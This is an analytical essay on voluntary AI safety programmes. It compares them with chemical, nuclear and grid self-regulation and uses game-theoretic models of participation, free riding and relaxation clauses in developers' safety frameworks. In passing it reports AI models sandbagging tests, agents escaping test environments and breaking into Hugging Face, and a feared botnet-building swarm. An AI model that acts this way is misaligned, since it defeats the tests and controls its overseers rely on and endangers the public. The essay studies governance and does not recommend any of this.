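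*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* estimates the effect of certification on accidents using records from 1,460 facilities owned by 956 firms between 1995 and 2010. It compares members with statistically similar non-members, before and after 2005. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents fall from 5 to 3 per 100 plants at members and from 4 to 3 at non-members. The estimated effect of certification is then the members' drop of 2 minus the non-members' drop of 1, or 1 fewer accident per 100 plants. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, but not of other changes that affected only members at about the same time, such as their new security programme.

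The question is even harder to answer because accidents are rare. If members had 500 plants and 2 accidents per 100 plants a year, they would have about 10 accidents a year, and chance would often move that number by 3 in either direction. A real improvement of 20% would mean only 2 fewer accidents a year, so researchers would need many years of data to be confident of it.

The evidence that the uncertified programme failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the certified one succeeded. King still thinks outside checks matter. He observes that the more successful programmes often use third parties, and that effective ones also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. But Responsible Care certifiers mainly confirm that a company has the required management system. A company could run such a system well and still set itself easy targets, and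 an audit under the White House accord has the same weakness.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

Supporters of self-regulation have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident showed that one badly run plant could threaten the future of all the others. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, takes its title from this shared vulnerability. Federal law also required every reactor's owner to help pay compensation after a serious accident at any plant.

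Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO. The institute worked in several connected ways:

- About every two years, a team of inspectors, some of them borrowed from other utilities, spent a week or two at each plant. They watched the staff at work as well as reading the documents.
- INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gave the report to the utility in confidence.
- At an annual meeting, the chief executives learned how one another's plants had done. A poor grade was humiliating, and the others had good reason to be angry about it.
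- The industry's mutual insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover and took the grades into account when it set premiums.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, could fine a utility or close its plant.

Rees relied on interviews and documents, so his book is much better at explaining how INPO worked than at measuring how much it achieved. The book shows that peer pressure alone worked slowly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The shutdown order gave INPO's criticism more force. INPO's president then told the utility's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left.

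INPO could also disclose its plant assessments to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that it did so twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The threat of disclosure probably mattered more than the two disclosures, since every utility knew that INPO could do it again.

American reactors improved. According to federal energy statistics, they produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and a plant with frequent safety problems can't run that much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted more than two significant safety events per reactor in 1985 and about one for every ten reactors by the late 1990s.

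It is impossible to say precisely how much of this INPO caused, because all the operators were members and researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Other things also changed. The NRC tightened its own rules on equipment, training and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. In the 1990s, electricity markets opened to competition, and an idle reactor became more expensive for its owner. INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit for better training and for spreading lessons between plants, because it did that work directly.

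Even INPO and the NRC together missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, while both bodies were inspecting the plant.

### Electricity: voluntary until the lights went out

After a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, utilities set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write rules for keeping the grid stable. Nearly all the large utilities took part and were expected to follow the rules, but NERC could not fine those that didn't. By the late 1990s NERC was asking Congress for enforceable standards, because competition had given utilities new reasons not to comply. Congress debated the idea for years without passing a law.

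On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, so its operators didn't understand the problem in time to contain it. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint American and Canadian investigation found several violations of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

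Congress authorised mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put NERC in charge of enforcement under its own supervision, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation. After an outage in Florida in 2008, the utility responsible agreed to pay $25 million. The industry still contributes its expertise by drafting most of the standards, but compliance is no longer voluntary.

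The absence of another blackout on the scale of 2003 is weak evidence that the change worked. If such a blackout happens about once in 20 years, there is a 40% chance of going 18 years without one even if the change had no effect.

A failure in Texas is more informative because the binding rules didn't cover the precautions involved. In February 2011 cold weather disabled power plants, and grid operators had to cut off about 4,000 megawatts of demand. Federal officials and NERC recommended that plants prepare better for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another storm forced operators to cut off about 20,000 megawatts, and more than 200 people died. Most of the plants that froze did so at temperatures they were designed to withstand. The 2021 storm was colder and longer, so the two events aren't directly comparable, but ten years of voluntary guidance had clearly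 not prepared the plants well enough. NERC has since written binding standards for cold weather.

### The programmes compared

| Programme | Penalties | Outside checks | Coverage | Legal backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None built in | 16 companies | None | Outsiders could confirm about half of the promises |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | None built in | 20 companies | None at first; some places now require frameworks | 12 of 20 published, with weak content |
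| Responsible Care before 2005 | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None required | Most of the industry's output | None | More pollution than at similar non-members, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Loss of membership | Compulsory certification | Members of the trade association | None | Effect of certification hard to isolate |
| INPO | Shame, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Inspections by INPO, and separately by the regulator | Every US nuclear operator | A regulator that could close plants | Large improvement, with the credit shared |
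| Grid rules before 2007 | None | Limited reviews by the industry | Nearly all large utilities | None | Known violations contributed to the 2003 blackout |
| Grid rules since 2007 | Up to $1 million a day | Audits, with federal supervision | All significant users and operators of the US grid | Federal law | No repeat of 2003, but serious failures where rules were missing |

Wide coverage clearly wasn't enough by itself. The grid rules had it before 2003, and Responsible Care covered most of its industry. INPO had no power to fine anyone, but a utility that ignored it faced anger from the rest of the industry, higher insurance premiums and perhaps an NRC inspection. SAFA's planners could copy INPO's inspections and its meetings of chief executives fairly easily, but they could not supply the insurer or the regulator themselves.

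### Why AI may turn out differently

AI changes much faster than these industries did. A reactor in 1990 was largely the same machine as in 1980, so an inspector's experience still applied. King and Lenox published their results eleven years after Responsible Care began, and certification became compulsory five years after that. If an AI programme took 16 years to correct its main fault, most of the models it had checked would no longer be in use.

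AI developers also face more competition than nuclear utilities did. In INPO's early years most utilities had regional monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety from their customers, so a utility that spent more on training didn't lose business to a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers, and some of their rivals are Chinese companies with open models. In this respect AI is closer to chemicals, an industry with many domestic and foreign rivals, where the programme without penalties did badly.

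The harm from AI is also harder to measure. Researchers studying earlier programmes could count tonnes of chemicals, reactor shutdowns and hours without power. No comparable data exist for the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon, and if the worst outcomes never happen, nobody will know whether a programme prevented them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that older industries learned safety from successive accidents, while some AI accidents could be irreversible. It also lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, a problem reactor inspectors did not face.

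Other differences favour AI. Six companies signed the White House accord, compared with about 180 in Responsible Care, so each can watch the others closely and would find it harder to escape notice. Outsiders can test a released model remotely, whereas nobody could test a reactor without the owner's permission. If developers choose to keep detailed records of every test and every action an agent takes, an auditor can search millions of those records in a few days.

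All three older industries reformed only after a disaster or a serious accident. The 2026 escapes from test environments were a milder warning for AI developers and apparently killed nobody. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths either, and the nuclear utilities had INPO running within the year. But the utilities already had a federal regulator that could shut their plants and was drawing up new rules.

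## Who joins and who stays out

Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but no AI safety programme has yet attracted every leading developer.

### A model of the decision to join

Suppose six equal developers can join a programme. Joining costs a developer 10, mostly in testing and delayed releases. Each member's restraint makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 3 to every developer, whether or not it has joined. With k members, each member has a net gain of 3k − 10 and each outsider gains 3k.

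| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

If all six developers join, each gains 8. But a developer that leaves the full group saves 10 and gives up only 3, so it gains 15 instead. Joining leaves a developer 7 worse off however many others have joined, so if each decides separately, nobody joins and they all gain nothing.

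The agreement could include a rule that it binds no one until four developers have joined. With exactly four members, each member gains 2. If one leaves, the agreement lapses and that developer gains nothing, so all four stay. Each of the two outsiders gains 12 and would gain only 5 as a fifth member, so both stay out.

A rule requiring all six developers to join would not be credible, even though each would lose its gain of 8 by refusing if the rule were enforced. If one developer refused, the other five could drop the rule, go ahead and gain 5 each, leaving the refuser with 15. A rule requiring five fails in the same way, because the remaining four would still gain 2 each. A minimum of four is credible, because three members would lose 1 each by going ahead and so would give up.

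The rule doesn't determine which two developers stay out, and each of the six would like to be one of them. A developer that publicly rules out joining has an advantage, because the others then have to decide whether to go ahead without it. In this model, Zuckerberg's early opposition to common standards would have that effect even if he sincerely thinks they are a bad idea. The developers could also end up with no programme because they all wait for one another.

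Economists first worked out this logic for price-fixing. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) call a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Outsiders always earn more than members in this model, because members restrict their output to raise the price while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. Yet an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel, because a firm's departure can lower the price enough to leave that firm worse off. In one example, the only stable cartel has three members however large the industry, so its share of firms falls from half in a six-firm industry to 5% in a 60-firm one.

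In that model, leaving hurts a firm because the remaining members change what they do. In the AI example, the minimum of four makes the other members change what they do. Without it, they would carry on as before and the leaver would lose only 3.

International treaties raise the same problem, since no higher authority can enforce them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of treaties that countries keep purely out of self-interest. In both, a treaty improves little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so this result is less discouraging for AI than for the climate.

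Participation in real treaties seems to fall as the obligations grow. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counts 186 parties to the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no specific limits on emissions. Only 38 industrialised countries originally accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States later withdrew. Even the limits that countries accept are often close to what they would have done anyway. An agreement may therefore have many signatories because it requires very little. Six companies joined the White House accord, which has no common criteria, while SAFA, which would have them, has three planners. But membership can grow, as it did in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, from 26 countries in 1987 to 181 by the time Finus wrote.

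Better safety research may not prevent a race between developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In the version of the model where the hazard rises linearly, the companies can still race each other even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can develop.

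### Programmes as clubs

A benefit that only members receive can make every developer better off joining, whatever the others do. If the benefit is worth 8, a developer that joins loses 10 and gains 11 (8 from the benefit and 3 from its own restraint). If all six developers join, each has a net gain of 16, while a developer that stayed out alone would gain 15. Any benefit worth more than 7 would be enough.

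In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs of this kind. A company could take the same precautions alone, but by joining it also gets the club's good reputation. They studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with government regulations. This is a better result than Responsible Care's early record on pollution, though the comparison is loose because obeying the law and cutting toxic releases are different things. ISO 14001 certification usually requires passing an outside audit, which Responsible Care did not require at first.

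The book *The Voluntary Environmentalists* stresses that each company weighs the benefits and costs as it sees them. Suppose five of the six developers value membership at 8 because they sell mainly to banks and hospitals, which want certified models. The sixth values it at 4 because it makes its money from advertising to consumers who never ask about certificates. The sixth would gain 12 as a member and 15 as an outsider, so it stays out. The other five gain 13 each and would get only 12 by leaving, so they stay in. The sixth developer may be just as careful as the others, but it has less use for the certificate.

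In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Jennifer Nash points out that companies can enjoy much of what an association achieves, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. Such benefits give companies no reason to join. If SAFA made the public trust AI more, for example, Meta would benefit even as a non-member. A certificate that hospitals require, or a discount on insurance, would help only members.

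Governments can offer members benefits beyond a good reputation. Coglianese and Nash give the example of Performance Track, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency gave members a low priority for routine inspections and lighter reporting duties. SAFA can't promise similar benefits without government help.

### When poor performers want the label

A valuable label also attracts companies that don't deserve it, a problem economists call adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists it among the main challenges to self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard, drawing partly on Lenox and Nash (2003). Responsible Care had this problem, since dirtier companies were more likely to join.

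Suppose a careful developer already meets a programme's rules, and the label is worth only 5 to it because its customers mostly trust it anyway. The label is worth 8 to a careless developer with a bad reputation, but meeting the rules would cost that developer 12. If nobody punishes cheating, the careless developer can join, ignore the rules and gain 8, so it has more reason to join than the careful one. As customers discover that the label means little, its value falls for both developers, and the careful one may no longer think it worth having.

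A penalty for cheating can keep some poor performers out and make others improve, depending on what compliance costs them. If the expected penalty is 10 (a 50% chance of losing 20), the careless developer would lose 2 by joining and cheating, and 4 by joining and complying, so it stays out. If complying cost it only 6, it would join, improve and gain 2.

A very large penalty can deter careful developers as well, because auditors make mistakes. If an auditor has a 5% chance of wrongly finding the careful developer in breach, a penalty of 20 means an average loss of 1, and the developer still joins. A penalty of 120 would mean an average loss of 6, which is more than the label is worth. Programmes with severe penalties therefore need accurate tests and a fair appeal, or careful developers may stay out.

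### Voluntary promises in a simulated race

Companies can also learn from how well their rivals do. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), using races between pairs of companies. Each race lasts about 100 rounds on average, and the winner's prize is much larger than anything the companies earn along the way. In each round, a company can work safely, at a small cost, or unsafely, which makes it 1.5 times as fast in the main examples. Unsafe work may cause a disaster that wipes out the company's own gains.

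The risk of disaster determines whether the companies have a problem. Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so the unsafe pair does better if that risk is below about 33% (1 − 1/1.5).

Suppose a company decides alone, and its rival is equally likely to work safely or unsafely. If the company works safely, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of a quarter. If it works unsafely, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of three-quarters. That average is then multiplied by 1.5 for speed and by the company's chance of avoiding disaster. Working unsafely remains more attractive until the risk of disaster reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both companies would be better off if both worked safely, but each has an incentive to work unsafely.

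Han and colleagues then let companies promise beforehand to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both companies make it. A company can keep the promise, break it or openly refuse to make it. Some of those that keep it also punish a rival that breaks it, by slowing the rival's development, though this slows their own somewhat too. Companies in a population of 100 tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best.

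| Risk of disaster | Strategy that comes to dominate |
|---|---|
| Low | Refusing to promise and working unsafely |
| Intermediate | Promising, working safely and punishing cheats |
| High | Working safely without any promise |

Han and colleagues compared voluntary promises with a system that punished all unsafe work, whether or not the company had promised anything. When punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, that system suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low enough that taking it benefited the companies as a group. When punishment was less efficient, plenty of unsafe work continued at intermediate risks. Voluntary promises did better in both situations. They worked less well when punishing a company that broke its promise slowed the punisher just as much, and some companies then made promises intending to break them. Punishment by an outside institution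 gave similar results, although a weaker penalty reduced unsafe work less at intermediate risks.

The model supports penalties for members that break their commitments. It gives much weaker support for leaving alone the companies that refuse to join, because a disaster in the model harms only the company that took the risk. If an AI system helped someone make a weapon, most of the victims would be outside the company that built it. At a 20% risk of disaster, unsafe work is the better choice in the model, but the public would be unlikely to agree.

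The model also treats refusers in an uncomfortable way, because companies that would promise to work safely will instead work unsafely if their rival refuses to promise. Refusing therefore doesn't give a company an easy win over a cautious competitor. The real-world equivalent would be Google dropping its safety tests because Meta had not joined SAFA. Anthropic's policy of making some precautions depend on what rivals do is a milder version.

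Other assumptions make promises look easier to enforce than they are. Companies in the model always notice when a rival has cheated, and they can slow its development directly. A real programme may need an auditor to find the breach, and can usually only withdraw a certificate. The model also assumes that companies are equal, so it can't show what happens when the one that stays out is much larger than the rest.

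### Refusing, not being invited and falling below a threshold

A developer may be absent from a programme because it refused, because nobody invited it, or because its models aren't capable enough for the rules to apply. Only a developer that had the chance to join is a non-participant in the strict sense. The main developers have quite different participation records across the current programmes.

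| Developer | White House accord | EU code of practice | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed in full | Planning it |
| Meta | Drafted and signed | Refused | Not expected in the first round |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only | No role reported |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Attended the meeting but did not sign | Signed in full | No role reported |
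| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | No invitation reported | Not signed | No role reported |

**Microsoft and Amazon.** Hindustan Times lists Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of AMD and Palantir among the White House guests who did not sign the accord. It gives no reasons, and it isn't clear whether anyone asked them to sign. Zuckerberg had circulated his draft before the lunch, but Stan doesn't name everyone who received it.

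There are two possible explanations, both guesses, for why Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord. Bezos is not Amazon's chief executive and may not have wanted to commit the company. Microsoft and Amazon also sell other developers' models and may have wanted to know which duties would fall on them. A general dislike of safety commitments is less likely, because both companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and signed the EU code in full. Zuckerberg called the accord one that "the whole industry could come to", so they may yet sign.

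Meta explicitly refused to sign the EU's AI code. It argued that signing would hold back innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (August 2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had also complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows the code.

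A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) tells such companies to report their own measures and explain how these meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then be in the same position.

Staying out of the EU code therefore saves much less than staying out of a purely voluntary programme. A developer that refuses the code must still meet the Act, and may have to spend more to prove that it does. Refusing can save money only if the code demands more than the Act. Kaplan's complaint, if correct, would explain why Meta refused anyway. Meta may also have wanted to pressure the EU to loosen its rules. Google also had concerns about innovation but signed, so those concerns alone don't explain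 Meta's decision.

Meta has still not signed the code of practice, as far as public records show. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, called it the most notable company to have declined as of January 2026, and it isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. That list has 21 full signatories, down from the 26 reported in August 2025, but it still includes the large developers that signed at the start. Refusing may have become riskier since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers apply whether or not a company has signed.

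xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code, so it doesn't belong in a count of developers that refused common safety rules. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it "supports AI safety". It objected to other parts of the Act and the code, particularly the copyright provisions, as harmful to innovation. The Commission still lists xAI for the safety chapter alone, so the company has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

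Meta's absence from SAFA is harder to classify. 李 links Meta's expected omission from the first evaluations to the vague definition of a frontier model, which suggests the planners think its models fall below the threshold. But nobody has published the threshold, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a lot of influence over it. Zuckerberg's opposition to industry-wide standards suggests Meta would have refused an invitation, though there are no reports that it received one.

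None of the open-model developers is on record as refusing to join. Some may have models that are too weak to qualify, and others may never have heard from the planners. SAFA could clear this up by publishing the threshold, the scores of models near it, and the names of the developers it has invited. Until then, it would be unfair to call a small open-model developer a free rider.

The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the EU code. Any provider may sign it, and their reasons for staying out are unclear. An accord with the American president was never likely to include them. Many of China's best models are open, so their developers may also be among those SAFA's planners don't expect to cover at first.

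Chinese companies have made promises at home, however. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed body. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that these had much in common with Western companies' promises, including a commitment to red-teaming. Since August 2023, China has also required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Those checks concentrate on political and social content, so they are a poor substitute for tests of whether a model can help with weapons or escape its controls. But a Chinese developer that has signed none of the Western commitments may face more compulsory checks before release than an American one that has signed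 the accord.

### What a missing signature tells outsiders

Outsiders can infer more from a missing signature when the programme punishes developers for breaking its rules. Suppose there are ten careful developers and ten careless ones. Without penalties, perhaps seven of each group sign. Half of the signatories and half of the non-signatories are then careless, so outsiders learn nothing from whether a developer has signed. With penalties, perhaps seven careful developers and two careless ones sign. Of the 11 that stay out, eight are careless, or 73%. A missing signature is then a reason for concern, although three careful developers have also stayed out.

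The White House accord has no penalties, so the absence of Microsoft and Amazon is very weak evidence about their safety practices. A signature can also mislead, as when Mistral signed the EU code in full even though it had not kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Customers would learn more about how careful Microsoft is from its published safety framework and independent tests of its models than from the accord's list of signatories.

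## How much protection is left when a large developer stays out

How much protection is left depends on how harm adds up across developers. Some harms grow with the number of people who use badly guarded models, so a programme that covers most of the market still prevents most of the harm it would prevent if every developer joined. Other harms can come from a single dangerous release by any developer, so the programme's market share is a poor guide to safety. The numbers in the examples below are invented for illustration.

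### Harm that grows with use

Fraud mostly grows with the number of people who can use a chatbot that writes convincing scam messages. Suppose a programme's safeguards cut the harm from each member's models by 60%. If every developer joins, total harm falls by 60%. If Dogwood, a developer with 25% of all use, stays out, total harm falls by 45% (75% of 60%). If 10 percentage points of use then move to Dogwood because its models are faster or refuse less, the reduction shrinks to 39% (65% of 60%).

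If Dogwood's users are no more likely to commit fraud than other developers' users, the programme has lost about a third of its effect and is still well worth having. But fraudsters have reason to prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards. If Dogwood had 35% of all use but 60% of the fraud, the programme would cut total fraud by only 24%, because it would prevent 60% of the remaining 40%. The share of use that a programme covers can therefore greatly overstate its protection.

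### When one release is enough

An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could do enormous damage by itself, whichever company trained it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried about a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

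The table covers five hypothetical developers. Each has a 10% chance a year of causing such a disaster if it is outside the programme and a 2% chance if it is a member. Accidents at different developers are assumed to be independent.

| Members | Calculation | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> | 41% |
| Four, at 2% each | 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 | 17% |
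| All five, at 2% each | 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> | 9.6% |
| Four, after they relax to 4% each | 1 − 0.96<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 | 24% |

The four members achieve about three-quarters of the risk reduction that all five developers could. But Dogwood, which stayed out, now poses more risk than the other four together (10% compared with 7.8%). Even if the members eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 10%.

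The calculation doesn't include Dogwood's size, so Dogwood would add as much risk with 1% of all use as with 40%, provided its models were equally capable and equally badly guarded. A much bigger developer whose models couldn't carry out such an attack would add almost no risk. Size still matters indirectly, because revenue pays for the computing power to train more capable models.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described an extreme version of this problem in 1983, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a low, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its shore. The lowest stretch of wall determines how well everyone is protected, because the sea comes in there, and extra height elsewhere is wasted. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good.

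Escaped agents are a less extreme case, because each developer that improves removes a separate source of accidents. Deliberate misuse is closer to the island case. Somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. If Dogwood's model gives that help and is as capable as the others, refusals by the other four developers' models will do little to stop a determined person. The same programme could therefore prevent most accidents with agents but hardly any determined misuse.

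Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods. A citizen with the lowest wall can't rely on the neighbours' higher ones, so free riding is less tempting than when everyone's contributions add up. But the citizen will build only if they would lose enough in a flood to make it worthwhile, and an AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Another problem is that nobody on the island has a reason to build higher than the lowest wall.

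Amodei has applied similar reasoning to the White House accord, which his own company signed. He welcomed it but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he therefore wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its rivals had to bear the same costs, but his argument is still sound for catastrophes that one developer can cause alone. It is much weaker for fraud, where a programme keeps most of its value even if one developer defects.

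### How an outsider puts pressure on members

The 24% in the table comes from members relaxing their own safeguards. An outsider can cause this just by giving customers somewhere else to go.

Members seem to lose some ground to competitors by being cautious. Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. In October Amodei wrote that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic has a reason to publicize its sacrifices, though a false statement to investors could get it into legal trouble.

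Investors seemed less worried when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed training its next model. Its shares rose by about 7% the morning the news made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence, but there was no sign that investors expected customers to leave.

Members also feel pressure to release sooner. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter stating that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text. The letter is better evidence than a chief executive's speech because the signatories see these decisions from inside.

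The pressure is strongest when the outsider is close behind. Suppose Alder, a member, needs six weeks to test a finished model. If Dogwood's competing model is ten weeks away, Alder can run every test and still release first. But if it is only four weeks away, testing puts Alder two weeks behind, and its managers will start asking which tests are necessary.

Developers can resist commercial pressure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August OpenAI spent two weeks without running the training that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. But this was soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when carrying on as normal would have had drawbacks too. OpenAI has since called for shared capability thresholds, partly so that careful companies don't end up at a commercial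 disadvantage, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

### Policies that allow weaker safeguards

Some developers' safety policies explicitly take rivals' actions into account. This matters because voluntary commitments are the governance actually in effect for the most capable AI systems, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out.

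OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has the clearest clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI sets itself four conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
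- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. The last condition may allow a large increase in risk. If it only requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival, a member in the five-developer example could go from a 2% risk to 9% and still be safer than Dogwood at 10%. If all four members did that, the total risk would be 38%, close to the 41% with no programme.

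So the protection depends mostly on the third condition, which is weak when several companies apply similar rules separately. If one member relaxes from 2% to 4%, the total rises by 1.7 points, from 17% to 18.7%. Its managers might honestly judge that this isn't a meaningful increase. If all four members reach the same judgement and relax, the total rises by nearly 7 points. A shared programme could prevent this by requiring members to assess any relaxation together.

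OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so the clause may change.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member described the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

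Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. When Anthropic changed the policy in February, Time magazine reported that the company had promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. On those terms, Anthropic would no longer have to delay if a rival caught up.

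Google DeepMind similarly warned in the September 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers apply them. Whether Google followed the framework's protocols might therefore depend on others adopting similar ones. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

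The companies have a reasonable case for relaxing safeguards against misuse. If Dogwood's model already gives anyone detailed help with an attack, a member that refuses the same request may inconvenience honest researchers and stop few criminals. The case for relaxing controls against escaped agents is much weaker. Dogwood's agents don't become safer when Alder's become more dangerous, so a member that relaxes its controls adds a second risk to the first. A relaxation clause would be easier to defend if it covered only safeguards against misuse, and only for help that people could already get elsewhere.

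Anthropic's argument about pausing is also incomplete. In the five-developer example, a member that pauses removes its own 2% and leaves Dogwood's 10% unchanged, so the world becomes slightly safer. The pause makes the world less safe only if it makes other developers riskier, perhaps because customers and staff move to them or the paused company stops producing safety research that everyone uses. Both are plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing them.

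### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The fastest team wins, and if its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of avoiding disaster.

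A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. How much a safe victory is worth to the other teams depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The other teams get nothing if enmity is 1, and half as much as the winner if it is 0.5.

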